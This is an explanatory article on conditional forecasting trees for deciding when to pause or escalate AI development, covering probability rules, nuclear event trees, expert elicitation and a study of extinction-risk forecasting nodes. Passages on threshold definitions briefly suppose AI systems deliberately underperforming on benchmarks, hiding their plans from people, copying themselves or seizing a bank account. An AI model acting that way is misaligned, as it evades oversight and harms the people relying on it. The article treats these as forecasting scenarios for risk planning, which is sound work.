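# Conditional forecasting trees for AI capability thresholds and decisions to pause or escalate

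## What a conditional forecasting tree is

A conditional forecasting tree is a branching set of forecasts in which each probability assumes that the events earlier on its branch have or have not happened. In AI policy, such a tree can help a company or government plan for an AI system that can do something dangerous, such as break into a power grid's control network without human help. Such a system may arrive soon, and the company or government wants to decide in advance whether to stop development, restrict it, or continue with better safeguards. There is no track record of such systems to show how often disaster follows, so the decision has to rest on forecasts. The tree records those forecasts and how they depend on one another.

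The basic unit of the tree is the node, an event that may or may not happen by a stated date. An example is an AI system breaking into a test copy of a grid operator's network without human help by the end of 2028. Resolution criteria are the written rules for judging whether the event has happened. They cover, for example, who runs the test and how many attempts the system gets. A branch is one route through the tree, with a yes or no outcome at each node. Every branch ends at the ultimate question, written U, which is about the distant outcome the tree is meant to help forecast. For AI, this outcome is usually some large harm.

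Some nodes are capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability with a way to tell whether a system has reached them. A threshold alone doesn't require any action. It becomes a trigger when someone attaches an action to it, to take when a system reaches the threshold or when they expect one to. The most drastic action is a pause, which is a halt to training, deploying or releasing AI systems above some level. Escalation covers the steps short of a pause, such as stronger safeguards, handing the decision to someone more senior, or a government restriction. The distinction between threshold and trigger matters because two people can agree on when a system will reach some level and still disagree about whether reaching it should stop anything.

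### The probability rules

A conditional probability is the chance of one event on the assumption that another has happened. With T for "a system reaches the threshold":

P(U | T) = P(U and T) / P(T)

This is the share of possible futures in which the harm occurs, out of all those in which a system reaches the threshold.

A forecaster can express the same belief as a multiple. The baseline risk, P(U), is the probability of the harm before anyone assumes that a node has happened. The relative risk of a node is then:

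Relative risk = P(U | T) / P(U)

A relative risk of 3 means that the forecaster would triple their estimate of the probability of harm on learning that T had happened. (Epidemiologists usually use the term to compare people exposed to a hazard with people not exposed to it, whereas here the comparison is with the forecaster's estimate before they know whether T happened.) The relative risk can't exceed 1 / P(T), because the probability that both T and the harm happen can't exceed the overall probability of harm. Someone who is 80% sure that a system will reach the threshold can therefore claim a relative risk of at most 1.25, since their baseline estimate already includes most of the effect of T happening.

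The chain rule gives the probability of a whole branch. It multiplies the probabilities along the branch, each one assuming everything before it. With R for a response such as a pause:

P(T and R and U) = P(T) × P(R | T) × P(U | T and R)

The law of total probability puts the branches back together. Either a system reaches the threshold or none does, so the overall chance of harm is an average over the two cases, weighted by how likely each one is:

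P(U) = P(T) × P(U | T) + P(not T) × P(U | not T)

Forecasters can also use this law to check their estimates for consistency. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, a post based on work with Rajashree Agrawal, Molly (2025) imagines an expert whose first guess at P(U) is 10%. The expert then estimates the probability of a related event, and the probability of U with and without it. Those three numbers imply a P(U) of 13%, which is inconsistent with the first guess. Molly thinks that considering the related event has helped the expert work out what they believe, and that they should keep adding nodes. That seems right when the three probabilities are easier to judge than P(U) itself, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the mistake could just as well be in one of the new numbers.

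### A small tree with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. The threshold is the break-in test above, with its deadline at the end of 2028. The harm is an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off power to a million people for a week, by the end of 2030. The response is a pause by the leading developers within a month of a system passing the test. A forecaster gives five probabilities:

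- 20% that a system reaches the threshold in time
- 50% that the developers pause, if one does
- 5% for the harm, if a system reaches the threshold and they pause
- 15% for the harm, if a system reaches the threshold and they don't
- 2.5% for the harm if no system reaches the threshold, since people using weaker AI tools might still manage it

| Branch ending in harm | Chain rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|
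| Threshold, pause | 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Threshold, no pause | 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.15 | 1.5% |
| No threshold | 0.80 × 0.025 | 2.0% |
| Baseline risk | sum of the three | 4.0% |

The risk once a system reaches the threshold is 2% (the first two rows) divided by 20%, or 10%, so the relative risk is 2.5. Half of the baseline risk is on the branch where no system reaches the threshold, and a pause tied to this trigger would not reduce that half. If the developers were certain to pause, the risk after the threshold would fall from 10% to 5%, but the baseline would fall only from 4% to 3%. These figures assume that the pause itself causes the gap between 15% and 5%, rather than the circumstances in which developers tend to pause.

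The tree needs four kinds of estimate:

- **When a system reaches the threshold.** Here, 20% by the end of 2028.
- **How likely the harm is after that.** Here, 15% with no response, against 2.5% if no system gets there.
- **How much a response would reduce the harm.** Here, from 15% to 5%.
- **Whether anyone would respond.** Here, 50%.

Someone who knows a lot about one of these may know little about the others. Trends in test scores are useful for forecasting the date but not much help in predicting how grid operators would cope with an attack, and neither subject is a guide to whether rival companies would jointly stop work.

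Different estimates can also produce the same baseline risk. If the forecaster decides that a pause would be useless, so that the harm has a 15% chance either way, the baseline rises to 5%. The baseline is also 5% if the forecaster thinks a pause would work as well as before but nobody would ever call one. These two forecasts agree about the overall danger but should lead to opposite advice, because a binding commitment to pause would achieve nothing in the first case and would reduce the risk to 3% in the second.

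An outside observer has to forecast whether anyone would respond, while a company setting its own trigger partly decides this for itself. The company still has to guess what its competitors would do.

### Nuclear event trees

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s and drew trees much like this one to estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in October 1975. The NRC describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates both how likely accidents are and what their consequences would be.

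An event tree starts with something going wrong. In the NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), the appendix on method, this is a broken pipe in the reactor's cooling system. Five safety functions then work or fail, in rough order of time: shutting down the reactor, cooling the core, removing radioactivity from the air in the containment building, removing heat, and keeping the building intact. Five two-way splits make 32 accident sequences, but many of these make no physical sense. For example, if emergency water never reaches the core, the core melts whether or not the pumps that recirculate the water would have worked. Another version of the tree leaves out the shutdown and splits core cooling into an early and a late phase, which also gives 32 sequences. The engineers cut these to 12 by removing such cases.

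They also warned that drawing events as separate splits does not make them independent. Most of the safety systems in their example run on electricity, so a single power failure would disable nearly all of them. Multiplying the systems' separate failure rates would therefore give a probability that is too small. The chain rule avoids this error only if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier failures have happened. The same applies to AI trees, where a single event, such as the theft of a model, could defeat several safeguards together.

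Experts could disagree enormously over such numbers. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts a dispute from around 1970 over how often a routine disturbance would coincide with a failed emergency shutdown. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Officials had long assumed that the odds of a severe accident were about one in a million, and Norman Rasmussen, the engineer in charge of WASH-1400, expected to confirm that. The 1974 draft study estimated one in 17,000. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, rather than the giant pipe break that designers had planned for.

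The NRC's own short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that an outside review committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and thought the summary understated how uncertain the probabilities were. It adds that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which WASH-1400 had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. One accident is weak evidence, but it suggests that a tree can help identify dangerous routes even when its overall probability shouldn't be given much weight. Rasmussen's team also had a growing body of operating data on reactor parts, while most nodes in an AI tree have no comparable data.

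The appendix also explains that event trees are a modified form of the decision trees that business analysts used, and that the engineers dropped the word "decision" because reactor safety systems are largely automatic. A tree about pausing AI development, however, includes a decision about whether to pause.

### Bayesian networks, and what the tree leaves out

A Bayesian network is a more general diagram. Arrows connect its variables without forming a loop, and each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, trace this family of models back to the geneticist Sewall Wright. Researchers developed the modern version in the late 1970s to model reading. Readers have to combine what they expect with what they perceive, as Pearl (2011) explains in *Bayesian Networks*. The tables grow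 quickly as influences are added. An outcome with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 probabilities, which is too many to ask someone for in an interview.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) simplify this in *Conditional Trees*. Each node is an event that either happens or doesn't, and each link has a single number, the factor by which the next event becomes more or less likely. In their made-up example, someone has an estimated 10% chance of catching a disease. Learning that the person has had a vaccine halves the estimate to 5%, and learning that they have also been near an infected person multiplies it by 3.5, to 17.5%. The people they interviewed for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, learned the basics in about ten minutes.

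This saving has two drawbacks. The factor of 3.5 applies only to vaccinated people, and the tree has no figure for how much exposure matters to anyone else. Multiplying by factors can also produce impossible probabilities, since a starting estimate of 40% times 3.5 is 140%.

The links also don't have to be causal. McCaslin and colleagues didn't restrict their interviewees to causes or ask whether a given link was causal. For example, an AI system winning a major mathematics prize might reasonably raise someone's estimate of AI-assisted cyberattacks, even though cancelling the prize wouldn't prevent any attacks.

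### Clusters of short-term questions

The other source of the idea is forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give accurate probabilities for real events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose team won a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, argued in *Edge Master Class 2015* that there was a trade-off between rigour and relevance in tournament questions (Tetlock, 2015). Questions with a clear answer by a fixed date tend to be about small things, while policymakers want answers to big questions, such as whether China will become more aggressive. Tetlock proposed asking a cluster of small questions that each give some evidence about the big one, for example about clashes around disputed islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea and Chinese defence spending.

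Tetlock suggested using likelihood ratios to connect the small questions to the big one. Each side in a debate estimates how probable an event would be if its own view were right, and how probable it would be if the other side's view were right. If one side's estimates are 60% and 20%, the event favours that side's view by three to one, and an observer who began undecided should give that view a 75% probability after the event happens. A conditional tree usually uses the reverse, the probability of the big outcome given the small event, but Bayes' rule converts one into the other.

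Short-term events are also more practical to forecast because nobody has to wait decades to find out who was right. Tereick points out in *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts* that questions with earlier answers make it possible to reward accurate forecasters, identify the best ones and give all forecasters feedback.

Margaret Levi, a political scientist at the same class, doubted that the events on the list would together show that China was becoming more aggressive, since it might do several of them for separate local reasons. Tetlock conceded that the conclusion did not necessarily follow, and claimed only that the answers would favour one side of the debate. A conditional tree partly answers this objection, because the forecaster has to put a number on how much each event would shift the final estimate. That number is still a judgement, so Levi's doubt applies to it as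 much as to the original list.

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, tried a simplified version of Tetlock's proposal at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wrote three scenarios for 2025, broke them down into measurable trends such as trade between the United States and China, and asked a crowd of forecasters to predict each trend. They then measured how far the crowd's forecasts departed from a projection of past data. They averaged these departures within a theme, such as rising tension with China, but did not calculate a score for each whole scenario because they thought that, with so few measures, further calculation would magnify the errors without adding insight. The project therefore had no counterpart to P(U | T), and readers had to judge how much a given trend should change their minds about a scenario. That may be enough for the use Page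 and colleagues had in mind, a warning system that would prompt officials to rethink their strategy, because rethinking takes little effort and a false alarm does little damage. A pause is far more disruptive, so a case for one needs an estimate of how much more likely the harm has become.

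## Choosing the events a tree branches on

A tree can provide that estimate only for events someone thought to include. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people to find such events, in a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and was published in August 2024. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause the world's population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

### The interviews

The researchers held 24 one-to-one interviews of about an hour each. Twenty-one were with experts, mostly on AI risk, and three were with superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-term questions. The interviewer briefly explained trees, asked for an initial probability forecast on the ultimate question, and asked what might raise or lower it over the coming decades.

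Interviewees spent most of the hour on the nodes. Each brainstormed events that could happen by a first date, that they thought were at least 10% likely, and that would greatly raise their estimate of the probability of extinction. They chose the best event or combined several, described it in more detail, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened. They then did the same for a second and third date, so that the nodes traced one path of growing danger. The default dates were 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these worked badly for people who expected fast progress, so the interviewers began letting people choose their own. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would get $1,000.

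The 10% floor keeps out events that would settle the argument but almost certainly won't happen. It also means a node can multiply the risk by ten at most, since relative risk can't exceed 1 / P(T). The experts' nodes multiplied it by 1.89 on average. The floor was hard to enforce because interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events and the interviewers didn't ask how likely each node was, which they later regretted. They also wondered whether 10% was too low, because people may anchor on it when likelier events would be more informative. They always worked from the earliest date to the latest, so nobody knows whether working backwards from the catastrophe would have produced different nodes.

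McCaslin and colleagues wanted a mix of people who expected fast or slow progress and high or low risk. They recruited through their funders and their own contacts, and their sample skewed toward high estimates of risk. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The median expert in an earlier tournament had said 3%. The study included three superforecasters to represent people who thought the risk was low.

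This skew affects which nodes exist. Fifteen of the 21 experts named warning signs to do with alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Although other forecasters could later rate those nodes as uninformative, they could rate only nodes that someone had proposed. In most interviews, the interviewers also looked only for signs of rising risk. A tree built that way may help someone decide when to start a pause but has few nodes to help them decide when to end one.

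### From a phrase to a question

A team of eight turned the interview notes into forecasting questions. For each node, one writer drafted several versions and compared how much of the original idea each one kept, and whether it could resolve "yes" when the idea hadn't come true or "no" when it had. The writer also compared how easily someone could judge the outcome and how much a forecaster would have to hold in mind. The interviewer had the final say.

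The writers also moved thresholds and dropped conditions when one answer looked nearly certain, because forecasters learn little from an answer they already expect. One expert had imagined the heads of safety at four AI organisations assigning a 95% probability to extinction if someone trained a human-level AI with existing methods. The final question set the threshold at a median answer above 50% for extinction within 20 years.

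A node about people losing control of their own affairs shows the whole process. The interviewee described a "warning shot" in which AI leaves many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some important administrative area, for example by putting them on a blacklist. It would cause significant harm, and the response would be inadequate. In the final version, any one of five conditions is enough if it happens by 2030:

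| What AI systems do in one country | Threshold | Comparison the writers gave |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze assets | 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for a year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over possible financial crime |
| Stop people voting | 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy's national election | Felony convictions bar about 2.5% of voting-age Americans |
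| Restrict movement | More than 3% of residents for three months | The US No Fly List had 81,000 names in 2016 |
| Restrict internet access | More than 10% of the population for three months | None |
| Legally restrict housing or work | More than 5% of citizens for a year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

The comparisons helped set most thresholds well above what already happens, so that ordinary bureaucracy wouldn't count. The margin is thinnest for frozen assets. The British figure already equals about 1% of the population, although one person can hold several accounts and a freeze has to last a year to count. False positives are possible elsewhere too. A government that used an AI filter to block legal websites for a tenth of its people would meet the criteria even if officials fully controlled the filter.

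The final version also leaves out the inadequate response, but the same interviewee's node for 2050 keeps it. That node requires AI systems to unintentionally kill more than a million people, and a panel of experts to find within two years that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster by less than 10%. This is closer to the original idea, but it adds a panel and a delay.

When a node leaves out the response to an event, it is less clear which way the node should move a forecast. After the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the study, a reader asked why experts thought a warning shot would raise the risk of extinction, when it might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each node, and that this kind of warning shot might not provoke much reaction. In a separate project, a similar group of worried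 participants said a series of warning shots that killed many people would lower their estimate of the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave. The same broad idea can therefore raise or lower a forecast, depending on how the criteria are written.

### The one-minute filter

The interviews produced 75 questions, though more than a dozen never got full criteria, in some cases because they were too similar to others. A careful forecast took about 20 minutes per question, so rating all 75 would have taken each person 25 hours. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked eight superforecasters to spend about a minute on each question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. These estimates were enough to calculate a rough value of information (VOI), which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief about the ultimate question.

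Five proxies stood in for the worried experts. They were colleagues and collaborators who had spent a lot of time with these experts and should have been able to predict their views. The proxies ranked their ten best questions for each period and gave quick forecasts for those. Thirteen questions went through to the longer survey, eleven from the study and two popular ones from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The selection included questions that one or both groups rated highly and, as a check on the filter, two chosen at random from those both groups had put in the bottom half.

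The proxies did badly on the 2030 questions. When 11 real experts rated random subsets of the 13, their ratings had a strong negative correlation with the proxies' rankings. One of the randomly drawn nodes, about AI systems buying goods without human involvement, came second out of seven. For later dates the proxies did moderately well, with a positive correlation of about 0.4. The 2030 result gives no reason to trust the proxies on near-term nodes, which are the most likely to serve as triggers, though there were too few experts per question to show that the proxies were worse than guessing.

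The superforecasters' quick answers weren't much better at predicting their own later ones. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between their one-minute and 20-minute VOI scores was 0.03. A node about revenue from deep learning (the technique behind current AI) scored zero with everyone in the quick round and came second out of eight in the longer one. The rounds were two months apart, and some of the wording changed between them. In the quick round, a node about extinction-level viruses still had blanks in place of the figures for contagiousness and lethality. For later dates the correlation was 0.99, but only 0.1 to 0.4 among the four lower-scoring questions.

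The filter also removed the node about a million deaths. McCaslin and colleagues restored it in a later survey, where it had the highest average VOI of any question. The filter probably removed it because they had ranked nodes by the median of the quick forecasts, while one forecaster's very high rating accounted for most of the average. Using the median protects against careless answers, but it also discards a node that only one forecaster rates very highly.

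McCaslin and colleagues say the method's main limitation is how much labour it takes. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions afterwards. The team suggests collecting fewer nodes and writing only one or two questions per interview. The interviews did produce ideas that public forecasting questions hadn't covered. One team member compared 31 interview ideas about alignment with questions on forecasting sites and judged that only two were fully or mostly covered.

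### Four ways to define a capability threshold

The study's criteria for whether a system has reached a threshold rely on benchmark scores, expert panels and observed incidents. None uses a fourth option, a trial of how much an AI system helps people.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. One of the 2030 nodes counts a system as generally capable if it scores at least 85% in every subject of a 57-subject exam and 95% overall, explores the whole first level of an Atari game within 100 hours of play, and earns $100 million. Benchmarks give the earliest notice, because a developer can run one before releasing a system or even partway through training. A harmless system might pass because its training data included the answers, or because it is good at exams but poor at longer, messier work. Benchmarks can also miss a dangerous system if it deliberately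 underperforms or if the criteria include something irrelevant. For example, a system that could break into a power grid but scored 80% in accounting, one of the 57 subjects, would not count as generally capable.

An uplift trial measures how much an AI system helps people do a task by comparing a group that has access to it with a similar group that doesn't. Researchers have run one in a biology laboratory. Such trials take longer than a benchmark because researchers have to recruit people and wait for them to finish, but they can still happen before any harm. The result can be a false alarm if the system helps with a step that wasn't holding anybody back. For example, better laboratory technique makes little difference to someone who can't get the materials.

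A trial can also miss a real danger. Participants may be bad at using the system, or its safeguards may block requests that a stolen copy would answer. In a small trial, it is also hard to tell a real effect from luck. Suppose 10 out of 50 people succeed with the system and 5 out of 50 succeed without it. The system may have doubled the success rate, but luck could easily produce a gap that size. A trial that measures how much a system helps people also doesn't test for the danger that the system acts alone.

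Expert panels can judge things that no test covers. For the virus node, the interviewee suggested that an extinction-level virus was physically possible and that small groups could get the technology to make one. The final criteria require at least 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists to agree that making such a pathogen is possible or will probably become possible within 70 years. At least 30% must also agree that someone could probably make one for under $5 million within that time. This could give decades of notice, but the panel would be forecasting the danger rather than observing it. The criteria also don't mention AI, so progress in biology alone could satisfy them. A panel could also miss a danger if its members had no access to unreleased systems or remained split. Another node depends on one named researcher being at least 90% confident that a certain kind of AI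 exists, which avoids a split panel but relies on one person's judgement.

Observed incidents are the most direct evidence, but they usually come last, and if the first incident is the catastrophe, there is no warning. Counting minor incidents helps. The study's node on deceptive AI is met if a system from a leading lab causes $10,000 of damage and a panel then finds that it hid its plans from people. For comparison, the study notes that a workplace injury costs a British employer about $14,000 on average. But the node is also met if a lab publicly reports that one of its systems was deceptive, so a lab that candidly published its test results could trigger it without any harm having occurred.

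The study's node on power-seeking has a more serious flaw. The node resolves "yes" if developers try to disable or destroy an expensive system after it does something like taking over a bank account or copying itself. If the developers saw this and kept the system running, the node would resolve "no", even though that outcome is more dangerous.

Threshold definitions that give earlier notice are generally less closely connected to the harm. A forecaster should therefore expect a smaller relative risk when the threshold is defined by a benchmark score than when it is defined by an incident, and the tree needs a separate estimate for each definition.

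### Joining conditions with AND and OR

Many of the study's nodes combine several conditions. Requiring both of two conditions (AND) lowers sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases that the node flags, and raises specificity, the share of safe cases that it leaves alone. Accepting either condition (OR) does the reverse.

In this invented example, 100 out of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous. Two tests each flag 80% of the dangerous systems and 30% of the safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

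| Rule | Dangerous systems flagged, out of 100 | Safe systems flagged, out of 900 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| Both tests (AND) | 64 | 81 | 44% |
| At least one test (OR) | 96 | 459 | 17% |

AND suits several weak signals that each go off too often, while OR suits strong signals that each cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, such as the five conditions in the node about people losing control of their affairs. Either combination helps less if the tests make the same mistakes. For example, a second test adds nothing if a system hides its ability in both.

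McCaslin and colleagues found ten alignment questions that combined different themes, and eight of them used AND. Requiring every condition to be met makes a node less likely to happen, which is one reason the writers sometimes removed conditions.

Joining two events with AND can also lose the connection between them. One expert described powerful AI systems "wrecking" institutions such as democracies. The final criteria require a generally capable AI system and a decline in institutions, but not that the AI caused the decline. For the second part, it would be enough for the number of people under autocratic rule to rise by two million at democracies' expense, which could happen through a coup in one small country. The node could therefore resolve "yes" even if AI had harmed no institution.

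### Questions written by language models

McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models might make this work cheaper, and later studies have tested parts of that idea. Writing resolvable questions now seems to be the easier part. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. The agents searched the web, drafted 14,073 rough questions and added precise criteria to each. Other agents then checked the questions for quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could find the answer. Only questions with top marks on all three were kept, and removing duplicates left 1,499, about one in nine of the original drafts.

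A human forecaster checked 100 of these questions and judged that three had no valid answer. From that, Bosse and colleagues estimate a failure rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions accepted about three-quarters and thought that most of the rest were clear but trivial. All the questions were due to resolve within about three months, so they don't show whether the system can write criteria that will still make sense in 2030.

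Finding informative questions is harder. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) took 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. For each one, eight language models proposed an intermediate question that would resolve within about a month. Each proposed question was scored by how far the market's probability moved when the answer came in. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Only three of the eight models clearly beat the random moments. Scores correlated closely with general ability, so newer models may well do better. About 64% of the proposed questions resolved "no" because nothing happened in time, which resembles the human interviewees' preference for unlikely events.

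Small differences in wording had large effects. One market was on whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question on whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one on whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When police arrested two people, the market's probability jumped from about 24% to 43%, and Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. Because DeepSeek's question also required charges, it wasn't answered until four days later, when traders already expected them, and it scored 0.002 bits. Dai and colleagues also compared pairs of very similar questions that both had a numerical threshold. The thresholds differed in 84% of the pairs, and the answers differed in 24%.

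These results leave open whether a model can identify in advance what its own forecasts depend on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models forecast the same event many times, for 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions. It compared the points a model had named in advance with the factual points on which the forecasts disagreed and which could have changed the conclusion. For example, before forecasting whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model named the airline's cash position as important. If every forecast then makes the same assumption about cash, the cash position can't explain why the forecasts differ. The difference could instead come from how much weight each forecast gives to a rival airline's bankruptcy, if that varies.

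The two lists overlapped less than they did after a random reshuffling of the same items between them, so the points named in advance were systematically different from the ones that mattered. This doesn't mean that the models did worse than guessing, because the reshuffled lists draw on the same pool and so tend to resemble each other. Many of the forecasts came from small, cheap models. For the Metaculus questions, the model naming points in advance saw none of the research that the forecasts used, but for the basketball games it had read the same reports. Reber and colleagues conclude that important decisions require running many forecasts and comparing them.

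The expert interviews relied on the same kind of self-report, since people had to say in advance what would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this after the 2030 questions resolve, by asking the same forecasters for a new probability of extinction and seeing whether it has moved as far as they said it would.

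## Obtaining probabilities from experts, forecasters and AI systems

Once a node has resolution criteria, forecasters can assign probabilities to it. Let c be any node, whether a capability threshold or another event. A forecaster who has already given the baseline risk of the harm, P(U), can add three more probabilities: that c happens, P(c); that the harm occurs if c happens, P(U | c); and that the harm occurs if c doesn't happen, P(U | not c).

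### Checking one person's answers

The law of total probability connects these four numbers, so P(U) and any two of the others fix the last one. (The exception is a node that makes no difference to the harm, because then P(c) could be anything.) For example:

P(U | not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U | c)) / (1 − P(c))

In the invented power-grid tree, the baseline risk was 4%, the chance of a system reaching the threshold was 20%, and the risk if one did was 10%. The risk if no system reached the threshold was therefore (4% − 20% × 10%) / 80%, or 2.5%. McCaslin and colleagues used the same shortcut in their survey, which asked for P(U), P(c) and P(U | c). These were enough to calculate the rest.

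The formula also shows when answers contradict each other. A probability can't be negative, so P(U) must be at least P(U | c) × P(c). If someone puts the baseline at 1%, the node at 30% and the risk after the node at 5%, their answers are incoherent, because the branch through the node alone contributes 1.5%. The survey software required P(U) to be strictly greater than the product and prompted people once per question to revise answers that failed this check. The researchers contacted anyone whose final answers were still incoherent. They report that forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent answers.

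The survey apparently did not let people revise their initial extinction estimate. If so, someone who failed the check had to lower P(c) or P(U | c), even if their mistake was setting the baseline too low.

The check is also a weak test. One superforecaster gave the node about people losing control of their affairs a 0.5% chance, and said that it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, which is below the overall risk of 0.1%, so the answers are coherent. But they imply that half of the total risk comes from an outcome this person considers only 0.5% likely. McCaslin and colleagues judged that this was a real opinion rather than a misplaced decimal point. Showing people the implied P(U | not c), here also about 0.05%, would let them decide whether they believe it.

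The check also misses contradictions in the other direction. Suppose an expert gives a baseline of 60%, an 80% chance of the node, and a 40% risk if it happens. The last two multiply to 32%, which is below the baseline, so the answers pass, but P(U | not c) would have to be 140%. Someone with a baseline below 1% is unlikely to make this mistake, but some of the experts had much higher baselines.

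### The cost of a full tree

You can't work out how much two nodes together would change a forecast from how much each would change it alone. The second might add nothing after the first, or the two might be dangerous only in combination. A full tree therefore needs estimates for every combination, and n yes-or-no nodes have 2^n of them. Each combination needs two numbers, its own probability and the probability of harm if it happens, except that the last combination's own probability can be calculated from the others because they must add up to 100%. Four nodes require 31 numbers, and ten require 2,047, which would take one person about 34 hours at a minute per number.

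McCaslin and colleagues asked for probabilities for every combination of outcomes at four nodes, and only from their superforecasters, because the task was so laborious. Two nodes had 2030 deadlines: people losing control of their affairs to AI systems, and experts judging that extinction-level viruses were feasible. The other two had 2050 deadlines: AI systems killing a million people without an effective response, and developers trying to disable a power-seeking system. Each person received a spreadsheet with their own earlier answers and all sixteen combinations, in randomly ordered blocks. They filled in a probability for each combination and a probability of extinction if it happened. The researchers made sure the sixteen probabilities added up to 100% and showed each person the overall risk of extinction that their answers implied.

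Seven of the eight superforecasters responded, mostly in February and March 2024. The group's estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey in July 2023. Two people raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five kept theirs. The 4.2% answer alone contributes 0.6 percentage points to the group's average. McCaslin and colleagues say that the two may have changed their minds because of events since July or because they had thought through the scenarios. There was no comparison group that skipped the exercise, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

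Long lists of combinations also tire people out. Das, in *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, considers a company whose efficiency depends on morale, training and management, each with five levels. An expert would have to describe the company's likely efficiency in 125 situations. Das expects neighbouring answers to be mostly consistent, but distant ones to be inconsistent because the expert gets bored. Experts also have trouble imagining the results of situations that make little sense, such as very high morale in a company with untrained staff and incompetent managers.

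Das suggests asking only about natural combinations. The expert fixes one factor at one level, assumes the others are at the levels that usually go with it, and estimates the result. That takes 15 questions rather than 125. The expert also says how much weight each factor deserves, and a weighted average of the 15 answers fills in the rest. Ten yes-or-no nodes would require 20 questions and ten weights. But a weighted average can never be higher than the highest answer in it, so the method can't represent two events that are catastrophic only together unless one of the 20 questions already combines them. Das defends the method mainly by arguing that it resembles how experts think, because there is rarely an independent set of answers to compare it with.

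Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that it would be crazy to ask people to forecast 2^10 branches, whereas an AI forecaster would only need somewhat more computing to do it. The accuracy of AI systems on conditional questions therefore matters particularly to anyone who wants to build a large tree.

### Four ways of questioning a group

Suppose five experts estimate P(U | c) for the same node at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 4% and 30%. Established procedures for combining such estimates into one figure differ in whether the experts talk to each other and in who decides the result.

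In **Delphi**, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and often their reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The organiser usually reports the median of the last round. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two. Many of those experiments used students and questions with known answers, which is very different from asking experts to forecast extinction.

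In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert privately gives lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. The group then discusses the differences, everyone privately answers again, and the organiser averages the second answers. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people in eight groups about 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages almost always did better than individuals, and discussion improved the estimates further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. Discussion seems especially useful for conditional questions, because experts may imagine different versions of the condition. For example, one may answer 30% after imagining a warning shot that frightens governments into action, while another answers 0.1% after imagining one that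 governments ignore.

**SHELF**, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, goes further. After private estimates and a discussion, a facilitator helps the group agree on one probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to them. In the example, this distribution could fall anywhere between the extremes, depending on whose reasons were most convincing. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed ways of getting experts' beliefs into statistical models and named SHELF as one of the few tools still in active development. It concluded that nobody had adequately demonstrated the practical value of such methods. A fair test would need highly qualified people to spend weeks or months building models with unfamiliar software.

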